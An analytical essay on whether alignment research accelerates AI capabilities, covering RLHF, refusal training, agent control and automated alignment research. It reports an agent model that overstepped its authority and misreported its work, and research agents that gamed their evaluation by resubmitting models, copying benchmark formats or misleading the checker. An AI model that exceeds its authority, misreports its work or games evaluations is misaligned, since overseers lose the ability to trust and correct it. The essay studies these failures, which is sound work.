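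Even a model that respects its limits can annoy customers by asking too many questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's warning to developers that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructing it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. The model should stop when the scope of the task changes substantially or when it needs a decision, and check in before doing anything irreversible. Customers can then decide how much checking they want, and some will presumably choose less than OpenAI's safety staff would.

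### Automated alignment research

If misalignment delays products, a cheap way to find fixes is valuable to a developer. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents could find fixes for ten known problems, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Chen did the work during an Anthropic fellowship, and Kirchner works at Anthropic.

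For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the result where the others could see it. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model as training data. A separate program scored every trained model on three to five safety benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed:

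$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a model that closes 64% of one gap and 36% of another scores 48%, and a model that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. This stopped the agents from succeeding by improving on only one benchmark.

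For all ten problems, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they outperformed the untrained models in nearly all of the longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behavior.

The researchers compared the agents with people who had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the problems.

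| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven problems | About 150 scored methods per problem |
| Time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours per problem |
| Could revise after seeing results | No | Yes |
| Cost | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour per agent for running the model |

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result and could not improve on their first attempt. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high. The prices may matter more to a developer than who did better. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding training, while a person who spends eight hours on one idea costs $1,200.

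The researchers rejected any fix that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the reported fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all ten. Several of the results share a starting model, however, so they are not independent. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points in one case and 5 in another, while knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten. So these alignment fixes did not make the models more capable, and they probably made them worse at following precise instructions, which customers value.

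For a week, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior at once in a larger model, with 32 billion parameters. The best version scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

In a test closer to what companies do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a test covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers caution that this result does not show how the model would do on problems they did not measure.

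The researchers caught the study's agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, while a few copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that much alignment research involves vague tasks that people supervise poorly, so automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices.

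That concern applies to GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied problems that already had good tests, and they note that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which makes every experiment slow. Gradually exceeding its authority during a long job is probably one of those failures, so the study does not show that a few hundred dollars' worth of agents could have saved the release.

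Automated alignment research could also spill over directly into capabilities, because the agents' search does not depend on the scores measuring safety. The researchers published the system's code, so someone could replace the safety benchmarks with mathematics tests and run it. This one publication probably has a small effect, since others were already testing whether agents could automate this stage of training in general.

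### Earlier releases and who pays for the fix

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the argument that alignment work speeds up AI. OpenAI had a model that was better at finishing complex work, but could not sell it because the model overstepped its authority and misreported what it had done. With a reliable fix in September, OpenAI could have kept its October launch and collected the extra revenue. Step 2 of the argument holds strongly here because OpenAI could not sell the product at all without control. The spillover from control research would be mostly indirect, because the studies of instruction ranking suggest that it adds very little to capability.

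The length of the delay roughly limits the size of this effect. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October the shelved model would have launched. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol during the delay, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have earned. The pause in training could matter more for timelines because it directly delayed capability work, and better control of agents might have shortened or prevented the pause.

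A fix can also lead a company to release a model sooner without making it safer. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents optimize a single prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but almost none on two others, and the score on one of those got worse. A company that relied on the first benchmark would release its model sooner with little improvement in alignment.

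The same commercial pressure gives developers a reason to pay for fixes themselves. OpenAI has worked on instruction ranking since 2024, NVIDIA is studying it too, and Anthropic is supporting research into automating such repairs. This makes outside work on the problem highly replaceable. Suppose OpenAI would have needed seven weeks to correct its model alone, and a university's method shortened this to six. The university's spillover is one week of extra revenue, even if the company could not have released the model without a fix. An outsider who publishes a method may still have a larger effect, because the method also reaches developers that were further behind or unwilling to pay for the research.

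Developers have the least reason to fund fixes for failures that their tests miss, such as when an agent stays within its limits only if it recognizes a test. Fixing such a failure would not speed up a release, because the failure was not delaying it. Research that exposes the failure could delay the next model, as OpenAI's own tests delayed this one.

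## Rules for judging spillover, applied to the cases

Better control of agents can bring a product launch forward by weeks without raising a model's mathematics scores. Whether researchers should do such work depends on the rule they apply, and people who argue about spillover often have different rules in mind. Three rules cover most of the positions:

- The strict rule forbids alignment research that advances capabilities at all. A narrow version counts only direct spillover, and a broad version counts indirect spillover as well.
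- The differential rule allows alignment research to advance capabilities as long as it advances safety more.
- The net-risk rule allows work that leaves the world at lower risk than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for what other people would have done anyway.

Suppose a researcher applies a method to a model and measures the change in its capability, Δ*C*, and the change in its safety, Δ*S*. The narrow strict rule requires Δ*C* to be zero or less. The differential rule is harder to state, because it isn't obvious whether five points on an honesty test are more than three points on a mathematics test. One solution is to compare the safety gain with the gain that usually comes with greater capability. If *f*(*C*) is the typical safety score of models with capability *C*, the rule requires

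$$\Delta S > f(C + \Delta C) - f(C)$$

The right-hand side is the safety that developers would have gained by making the model more capable in the ordinary way.

The net-risk rule depends on more than the model. Let *B* be the reduction in risk that the work brings and *H* the increase in risk from faster AI development. Let *q_B* and *q_H* be the shares of *B* and *H* that other people would soon have brought about anyway. The rule requires

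$$(1-q_B)\,B > (1-q_H)\,H$$

Suppose the benefit *B* is 10 and the harm *H* is 4, in arbitrary units. If others would have brought about 90% of both, the benefit shrinks to 1 and the harm to 0.4, so the work is still good but matters little. If companies would have found 90% of the commercial uses anyway, but others would have achieved only 20% of the safety benefit, the benefit is 8 and the harm 0.4. If those two shares are reversed, the benefit is 1 and the harm 3.2, and the researcher should not do the work. Replaceability justifies harmful work only if it applies more to the harm than to the benefit. This is why Christiano's defense of RLHF depends on the claim that alignment researchers got a longer head start than companies did.

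*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against two justifications for work that advances capabilities. The first is that others would soon do the same work, and it cites Christiano's post as an example. The second is that researchers should get as much as they can out of existing systems so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture argues that the harm is much greater than it appears, and that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities is not enough. This puts the burden of proof on the researcher. Since nobody can measure *H* well, researchers could rarely prove that the benefit was larger, and the net-risk rule would forbid almost as much as the strict rule.

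### Measuring safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is a guide to judging whether a project reduces existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. It explains how researchers can check their work against the differential rule, and includes a diagram that plots three models by general capability and by score on a safety metric. Compared with the starting model, A, model B has a better safety score and the same capability, while model C is better on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B a clear improvement. They are less sure about C, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

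They recommend that researchers improve the balance between safety and capability or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. They give no formula for it, and a literal ratio would be a poor guide, since a researcher could raise it by making a model less capable and leaving its safety score alone. In practice they ask researchers to report two measurements:

1. How much the method improves its safety metric, such as accuracy on inputs designed to fool the model.
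2. Whether people can use the method to increase general capabilities, judged by its effect on scores that track them, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labeled photographs) or rewards in Atari games.

Their example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. An image classifier might flag a photograph of a species absent from its training data so that a person can look at it. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 50%.

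Among ordinary classifiers, more accurate ones also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A method that only improves accuracy moves a model along this trend and makes it no safer than its accuracy would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that other methods can lift a model above the trend without changing its accuracy much. The invented numbers below assume that each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of anomaly-detection AUROC.

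| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC | AUROC gain expected from accuracy alone | Narrow strict rule | Differential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | +2 | +2 | Fails | Fails |
| Y | +4 | +5 | +2 | Fails | Passes |
| Z | 0 | +3 | 0 | Passes | Passes |

Hendrycks and Mazeika would accept Y as an improvement in the balance, but they more cautiously advise aiming for Z and avoiding gains in general capability. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can study stronger models once the rest of the field has built them.

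Their paper also includes a checklist for researchers, with a question about whether the work advances any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness." InstructGPT would fail this question whatever its scores on ability tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training on users' preferences tends to make models more intelligent because users prefer smarter models, and they suggest teaching models lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge instead. InstructGPT's results on ability tests gave little support to their claim about intelligence.

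Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the checklist for some existing papers, and their answer for Jiminy Cricket shows how hard it is to reach zero spillover. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. Its creators sped up GPT-2 text generation in a popular software library so that their experiments would finish in a reasonable time. In the checklist, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research, but treat it as minor because other tools already offered similar speedups. The strict rule, taken literally, would forbid even this project. Hendrycks and Mazeika excused it partly because the speedup was replaceable, which is reasoning from the net-risk rule.

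### Who holds the strict rule

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts on doing safety research within mainstream machine learning. One of its three "pillars" is that safety research should have minimal effects on capabilities. This is close to the narrow strict rule, but it allows small effects, and they leave room for exceptions if safety research ever becomes impossible without capability gains.

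They reject the broad version. They accept that safety is commercially valuable, so better safety could bring dangerous AI closer even if capabilities stayed the same, but they consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also point out that a rule against every such influence would forbid too much, since even discussing the dangers of AI draws attention to it and may attract investment.

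In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Nate Soares (2023) writes as a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He calls pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social". Even so, he asks people to stop only if they do it directly and for its own sake, not if it is a regretted side effect of alignment research.

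A commenter asked Soares about a plan that would shorten timelines if it failed but go 10% of the way to aligned AI if it succeeded. It would also have a 20% chance of buying time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. The net-risk rule applies to this question, but Soares did not try to calculate an answer. He replied that much alignment research may be entangled with capabilities research, and that some people make tradeoffs he would not, but that his request was not aimed at them. Another commenter objected that no reader would think the post applied to them, since anyone can describe their work as alignment with regrettable side effects. Soares had acknowledged that some people would rationalize this way. The exemption makes his request easy to evade, but it also means he does not hold the strict rule.

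A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* claims that "Alignment IS capabilities research". If that were true, the strict rule would apply to all alignment research. The commenter, however, advises against building dangerous AI in the first place.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) is the nearest thing to a count of opinions. The company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They generally disagreed with the statement that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done", and with the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Yet they predicted that the community as a whole would see the two as incompatible. The strict rule therefore seems to be less popular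 than alignment researchers think.

More than 60% of these researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they did care about timelines. AE Studio suggests that they think capabilities research is moving too fast for alignment research to affect it much. That is a guess, because the researchers weren't asked for their reasons. AE Studio also has an interest in the question, since it does alignment research.

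One commenter abandoned the survey because it was long and some questions were poorly phrased, and expected the people who finished it to be more junior and less involved in the field than readers would assume. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and some were staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI systems. This answers part of the objection, but most respondents were under 30, and people who volunteer through two forums may not have the same views as researchers who don't read those forums.

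Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions about capabilities were unclear. The phrase "some probability" is a bigger problem. Almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so someone who wanted to forbid all work likely to do so could still disagree with the statement. The survey is good evidence that few alignment researchers want to forbid every project with any risk of spillover, but it gives little evidence of how many would accept the narrow strict rule that Woodside and Hendrycks nearly endorse.

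### Verdicts on the cases

The table applies the rules to the techniques and research projects discussed so far. "Narrow" and "broad" refer to the two versions of the strict rule.

| Case | Strict rule | Differential rule | Net-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | Narrow: close, with a few small gains and several losses. Broad: fails, because ChatGPT drew investment. | Passes if following instructions counts as alignment. | Disputed: estimates of the harm range from 1 to 16 weeks, and nobody has measured the benefit. |
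| Rewarding each reasoning step | Fails: it found correct answers the model rarely gave. | Unproven: Lightman and colleagues measured only accuracy. | Doubtful: others wanted it for accuracy anyway. |
| Building safety benchmarks | Usually passes: a test does not change a model. | Passes if scores do more than follow capability. | Good if the test exposes a neglected failure. |
| Reducing lies and flattery | Narrow: passes, because models learn no new facts. Broad: mostly passes, because many users like flattery. | Passes. | Probably good: companies have little reason to do it. |
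| Refusals and filters | Narrow: passes, because ability stays level or falls. Broad: fails if the company would otherwise have delayed the release. | Passes. | Depends on whether the company would have released the model anyway. |
| Ranking instructions for agents | Narrow: passes, because science and mathematics scores barely moved. Broad: fails, because a fix can speed up a launch. | Passes. | Small effect: developers already work on it. |
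| Automated alignment research | Narrow: the fixes pass, but the search system could also optimize mathematics scores. Broad: fails. | The fixes pass; the system is untested. | Unknown: it makes both kinds of research cheaper. |

The verdicts on RLHF depend as much on how capability and alignment are defined as on data. If following instructions is a capability, as it is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist, InstructGPT improved mainly in capability and probably fails the differential rule. If it is part of alignment, InstructGPT improved a great deal in alignment and hardly at all in capability. More experiments would not settle this, because people who disagree about the definition can accept the same scores.

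Most of the cases pass the differential rule, which is unsurprising because researchers develop alignment techniques by improving their scores on some safety measure and usually reject versions that score badly. The rule is more useful for excluding work such as step-by-step rewards, where researchers claimed one safety benefit but measured another. Whether passing the rule is enough to justify a project is a separate question.

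The strict rule can perversely favor refusal methods that make a model less accurate. DirectRefusal cut a reasoning model's accuracy nearly in half, so it passes the narrow version more comfortably than any method that preserves accuracy. But a developer is unlikely to adopt a technique that ruins its product. Woodside and Hendrycks make the same point about safety methods in general, so they don't ask researchers to reduce capabilities.

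The net-risk column is the most uncertain, mostly because it depends on what companies would otherwise have done. Researchers may never learn that, whereas they can usually measure a change in accuracy within days. Anthropic's filters brought forward the sale of Fable 5, which counts against them. But if a rival had been about to release a similar model without filters, Anthropic's filters might also have shown that a safer release was possible.

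A commenter on Soares's post argued for relying on measurement because researchers face less pressure to find clear safety goals when they can justify their work by saying that they have done the calculations and have good intuitions. The differential rule requires evidence that other people can check, but its two measurements leave out indirect spillover, which is the larger worry with RLHF.

### What the strict rule leaves

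The narrow strict rule still allows much empirical work. Most of the cases above pass it, and the fifth post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series lists many others. In it, Hendrycks and Woodside examine about a dozen research areas and ask how much general capabilities would benefit from progress in each.

| Research area | Why they expect little spillover | Exceptions they mention |
|---|---|---|
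| Power aversion (training models not to gain more power than they need) | It restricts a model's options, so it lowers capability. | None |
| Honesty | It is separate from accuracy. | Lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge and bring out more advanced abilities. |
| Calibration | Many methods adjust a finished model's confidence without changing its accuracy. | None |
| Anomaly detection | Most methods work with a finished model. | None of importance |
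| Trojans (hidden behavior that a secret signal sets off) | Methods of attack are too specialized to transfer, and the defenses serve safety. | None |
| Adversarial robustness | Training image classifiers to resist attacks makes them much less accurate on ordinary images. | Deceptive text examples written by people seem to improve general ability. |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | It had not helped researchers improve models. | Studies of how ability grows with scale |

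Two people who wanted the list to be long made these judgments in 2022, and some have held up well. The MASK experiments raised models' honesty without teaching them any facts. Scores on ANLI, a set of deceptive questions written by people, tracked capability, as the exception for text would suggest.

Transparency research is more disputed. One commenter on Soares's post argued that tools for looking inside a network are also debugging tools, and would speed up capabilities research as similar tools have done in other fields, such as computer graphics. Another asked for one example of a major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena Hierarchy, a network design intended to handle much longer texts, whose creators cited Anthropic's research on the parts of a network that continue patterns. A citation doesn't show that the research was decisive, and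 the commenter who suggested Hyena was unsure whether it would work as promised. The example is weak evidence of a large effect, but any effect counts under the strict rule.

Testing models can have side effects too. ARC Evals, now called METR, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own, and OpenAI described the tests in the document it published with the model. A commenter on Soares's post believed that this had inspired the creators of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by prompting itself. The commenter doubted that it made more than a few weeks' difference, because others were already building similar tools. They also thought the tests' benefits were probably much larger.

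The narrow rule also allows much of the work that researchers value most. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers were most excited about evaluating models and interpreting their internals, and least excited about theory. Someone who follows the rule could therefore spend a career on the field's most popular topics, with some caution about interpretability.

The broad rule forbids much more, including RLHF, the control of commercial agents, and filters at any company that would otherwise have waited. It may also rule out interpretability because, as Hendrycks and Woodside note, customers in fields such as medicine hesitate to use models that nobody can explain. Work on hidden trojans and power aversion is more likely to be allowed, since it does less to make today's products attractive. Hendrycks and Woodside mention the objection that power aversion would make models less valuable,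 particularly in war. The rule also allows most research that makes models less flattering or less willing to lie for a customer. Even the broad rule therefore allows a substantial body of empirical work, although it excludes most of what AI companies call alignment.

The rule comes close to forbidding everything only if it counts the faintest influences, such as the attention that a paper brings to AI. But theoretical papers also attract attention and may contain useful ideas, which was the concern behind MIRI's secrecy about its own theoretical work. On that reading, the rule gives no reason to prefer theory to experiments, and it would forbid nearly all research, not only "nearly all empirical research".

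### Restricting publication instead

MIRI's secrecy suggests another option, which is to do the research but limit who learns about it. Soares proposes something similar. He encourages people to work out why modern AI systems perform so well, preferably in a network across organizations whose members promise not to use their insights to push capabilities before they understand what they are doing. Such a network would let researchers check each other's work, which is impossible if they tell nobody about it.

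In his essay on dual-use research, Steiner thinks unpublished research has only niche uses, and that researchers should mostly avoid work that would be bad for others to know about. Secrecy does a lot of harm in alignment, because researchers outside the network will repeat the same work, and errors can go unnoticed longer when fewer people look for them. It also does little to stop indirect spillover from inside a company. If OpenAI's staff had kept their method for ranking instructions secret, competitors would have learned less, but OpenAI could still have sold a better agent.

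Restrictions work better when researchers can separate the harmful part from the useful part. Jiminy Cricket could have published its games without its faster text generation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could have released their ten fixes without the search system's code, though that would have made it harder for other researchers to check how the agents found the fixes.

For RLHF, restricting the product might have mattered more than restricting the papers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers describing their methods by April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT, and Anthropic kept its assistant for research. Neither paper set off a rush of investment like the one that followed ChatGPT.

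## Whether helping alignment more than capabilities is enough

Researchers who cannot or will not work in secret often fall back on the differential rule, which allows work that helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The rule is based on the idea of "differential technological development," a term that Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Bostrom's advice to slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it.

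Bostrom's advice is about the order in which technologies arrive. People are safer if they have a vaccine before anybody can engineer the virus. Comparing how much a project advances alignment and capabilities ignores this order. A project that brings alignment forward by a year and capabilities by six months speeds up a beneficial technology, as Bostrom recommends, but it also speeds up a dangerous one, which he recommends against. If researchers would have finished that alignment work in time anyway, the project has only brought the danger closer.

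### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares makes a version of this objection in *A note about differential technological development*. He sometimes hears researchers argue that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more, so it is good on balance. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it uses up calendar time, which extra researchers cannot replace. He explains this with a deliberately simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research (a person-year is one person's work for a year):

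- 900 person-years come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
- The other 100 person-years form four chains of work. Each chain takes 25 years, however many people join in.

If *n* people do the parallel work competently while others start on the chains, the time the whole field needs is

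$$\text{years needed} = \max\left(25,\ \frac{900}{n}\right)$$

for any *n* up to 180. With 36 people, the parallel work takes 25 years, the same as the chains. A thirty-seventh person doesn't bring the finish any closer, and neither does a hundredth. Soares imagines that AGI is 26 years away and that something shortens this by two years. The field then has 24 years for work that takes 25, so it fails, even if it got all 900 years of parallel research in exchange.

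Smaller projects can do the same damage together. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and 60 competent people will finish the parallel work in 15 years. Another team contributes ten extra person-years of parallel work and brings AGI forward by a month. Ten person-years is 1% of all the alignment research required, and a month is about 0.3% of 26 years, so the team can say that it helped alignment three times as much as capabilities. But the parallel work was already going to be ready 11 years early, and the chains still need 25 years, so the project cuts the field's margin from 12 months to 11. Twelve such projects would use up the margin, and a thirteenth would leave the chains a month short when AGI arrived, even though all thirteen teams could truthfully report a good ratio.

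Soares's examples of serial work are theoretical. He thinks researchers still lack the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization, and that such concepts come slowly. Somebody has to rethink a subject for years, as Einstein did for general relativity. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which last until a new generation learns them well enough to see their faults and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes. He puts the study of how existing models behave at the parallel extreme, because many people can do it at the same time. By that standard, most of the research that makes models more useful is parallel, including RLHF, refusal training and the ranking of instructions.

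Soares does not think researchers should avoid all spillover, and he is much more positive about theoretical work on agents, even though some of it could advance capabilities. He thinks that progress there depends more on steps that must happen in sequence, that the researchers involved are less likely to publish record-breaking results, and that mainstream machine learning would be slower to pick up a leaked idea. He also warns that if unusual research shortens timelines at all, it is more likely to shorten them a lot. He can therefore support one project and oppose another that has the same ratio of alignment to capabilities progress.

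### Shorter chains and later starts

The 25-year figure is invented, and Soares says his real picture is more complicated. Researchers also disagree about whether alignment research is unusually serial. The LessWrong question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* drew answers on both sides. Yudkowsky has argued that safety research is harder to divide among many people than AI research in general, while Christiano appears to reject this in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview.

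If the chains are short, the same project becomes beneficial. Suppose each chain takes five years, AGI is still 26 years away, and only 30 competent people are doing the parallel work. They need 900/30, or 30 years, so the field will be four years late. A project that contributes ten extra person-years now saves the 30 people four months and costs one month of timeline, so the shortfall shrinks by three months. Sixteen such projects would close it completely. In general, when the parallel work would finish last, a project that adds *P* person-years and shortens timelines by *δ* years helps as long as

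$$\frac{P}{n} > \delta$$

The verdict therefore depends on which kind of work would finish last, and the project's ratio is the same in both cases.

One commenter on Soares's note points out that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can absorb many people at once, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another replies that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers will be useful once somebody works that out. If the reply is right, Soares's model is too optimistic, because it assumes the parallel work can start immediately. If that work has to wait for the serial chains to finish, the field needs 25 years and then at least five more, so no number of people could finish in 26 years.

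Capabilities research may also include steps that must be done in sequence. A commenter asked whether Soares would apply the same model to building AGI. If those steps take a fixed time, a project that speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities research does not shorten timelines, and its spillover is harmless. The commenter suspected that Soares thinks AGI requires few such steps. The long wait for new data centers and chip factories gives the objection some support.

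Another reply is that some alignment work cannot start until models are more capable. One commenter gives the example of studying what individual parts of a network respond to. These parts are hard to interpret in a small network that reads handwritten digits, but most of them are understandable in large networks trained on millions of photographs. Such research could be serial and still have to wait for more capable models.

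In such cases, what matters is the gap between the arrival of the models that the research needs and the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose the necessary models arrive in 18 years, AGI arrives in 26, and the research takes ten years, so it falls two years short. The effect of spillover then depends on which date it moves:

| Effect of the project | Models needed for the research arrive | AGI arrives | Time for the research |
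|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 18 years | 26 years | 8 years |
| Both dates move by a month | 17 years 11 months | 25 years 11 months | 8 years |
| The needed models come 3 months sooner, AGI 1 month sooner | 17 years 9 months | 25 years 11 months | 8 years 2 months |
| Only AGI comes sooner, by a month | 18 years | 25 years 11 months | 7 years 11 months |

Christiano's argument that late safety work is worth more than early work rests on a similar picture. A commenter on Soares's note also cares most about such a gap, between when people understand the basic design of AGI and when strong superintelligence arrives. He values each doubling of it at about 0.5–1% of the future, and thinks that keeping the systems people build close to the limit of what is technically possible may help. Another reader asked why capabilities research by people who care about alignment wouldn't bring both dates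 forward equally. A third expects somebody to build superintelligence before anyone understands its design, in which case there would be no gap to lengthen.

Soares expects only a handful of years between the first crude AGI and something lethal. He thinks several groups will make the same discoveries at about the same time, secrets will leak, and excited people will convince themselves it is fine to continue. He doubts that talent and money will move into alignment at that point as readily as optimists predict. Even if they did, he thinks they would mostly speed up work that can be done in parallel, and he expects the shortage to be in work that can't.

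Researchers can't look up any of these numbers, so they can get a favorable verdict by picking a short chain or a large gap. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Soares posted the same note, a commenter called it a suspicious convergence when people conclude that the work they are already doing is good on balance. Most of that work's possible benefits to alignment lie in the future, so nothing observable contradicts the estimate. Critics have the same problem. Soares helped lead an institute known for theoretical work, and in his model theory is the bottleneck. That doesn't make him wrong, but his choice of 25 years deserves the same suspicion as a capabilities researcher's choice of five.

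It helps if people commit to numbers before they know which conclusion the numbers will support. Before running its first experiment, a team could write down how much spillover would be too much and ask someone who expects the project to do harm to estimate the damage. The same standard applies to Soares, whom one commenter asked to quantify his concern. The commenter thought that nearly everything people do affects timelines a little, and that these effects are often smaller than others, such as changes in the attitudes of the people who will build AI.

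### When alignment pays for itself

Even a complete solution to alignment would protect people only if developers used it. A reader of Soares's note on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that alignment is not a vaccine that makes every AI beneficial once somebody invents it. Other companies and governments will keep training models, and they may not want to use anybody else's safety methods.

AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment techniques should ideally improve a system's performance, because even developers with no interest in safety would then have to adopt them to compete. Many people in the field instead treat a tax of zero, with no performance lost, as the best possible outcome. AE Studio starts from the premise that the pull toward more powerful AI is practically irresistible, and concludes that researchers should look for safety methods that developers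 will adopt as they pursue it. Developers would still sometimes choose between a little more performance and a little more alignment, but from a better starting point.

AE Studio hopes to find such methods in what it calls prosocial algorithms, which would make an AI system automatically consider how its decisions affect others. People prefer to deal with someone they can trust, so this design might make a system both safer and better at working with people. The company admits that this is speculative. Its more concrete evidence is mainly RLHF and techniques that serve the user, which were always the most likely to be profitable.

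In *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), AE Studio compares alignment with solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Georgetown, a traditionally conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar promised lower and steadier costs. AE Studio wants governments to bring about a similar change in AI by funding neglected research and by offering computing credits, grants and preferential contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods. It says it has designed a system for testing neglected ideas and needs government and industry support to expand it, so it would profit if policymakers accepted the argument. One commenter asked whether a government could tell real alignment work from capabilities work relabeled to collect the subsidy.

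The most important criticism concerns what the tax measures. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* separates three things that people might mean by it:

- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one
- how much harder transformative AI is likely to be if it has to be safe
- how much alignment work detracts, on average, from the usefulness of AI

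AE Studio's evidence is about the last of these, and that tax can be negative while the other two remain positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe system would take ten years to build and a dangerous one six. A technique that makes models both better behaved and more useful takes a year off each. Every company adopts it, and each finds that its own tax is negative. Safe AI now takes nine years and dangerous AI five, so the gap is still four years and dangerous AI arrives a year earlier.

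AE Studio accepted the distinction but replied that techniques for building safe AI would probably reduce existential risk if they were also powerful enough to move developers from dangerous systems to safe ones. In its best imaginable case, a technique is certain to eliminate existential risk and improves capabilities so much that nobody can compete to build AGI without it. The fastest route to AGI would then be a safe one, and the commenter's first two quantities would be negative too. No existing technique comes close to this. AE Studio writes that the methods it lists are highly unlikely to be enough to align superintelligence, and that more capable models have more tools for getting around human oversight.

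Other critics question whether the alignment tax is negative even for today's products. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on an alignment technique that improves performance by two points, or on ordinary training that improves it by three. The technique improves the model, but by one point less than the training would, so a profit-seeking developer would choose the training. AE Studio replies that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities. That is possible, but a list of techniques that raised scores doesn't show it, because each technique would have to beat other uses of the same money.

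Another commenter distinguishes a technique from its uses. A developer can script an agent to think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, while also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, which is a small positive tax. Researchers who invent such a script for safety have still given capabilities developers something useful that takes almost no effort to adopt. AE Studio agrees that many techniques are like this, but says it is more interested in those that cannot improve alignment without improving capabilities. It therefore ranks highest the techniques that would rank lowest under the strict spillover rule.

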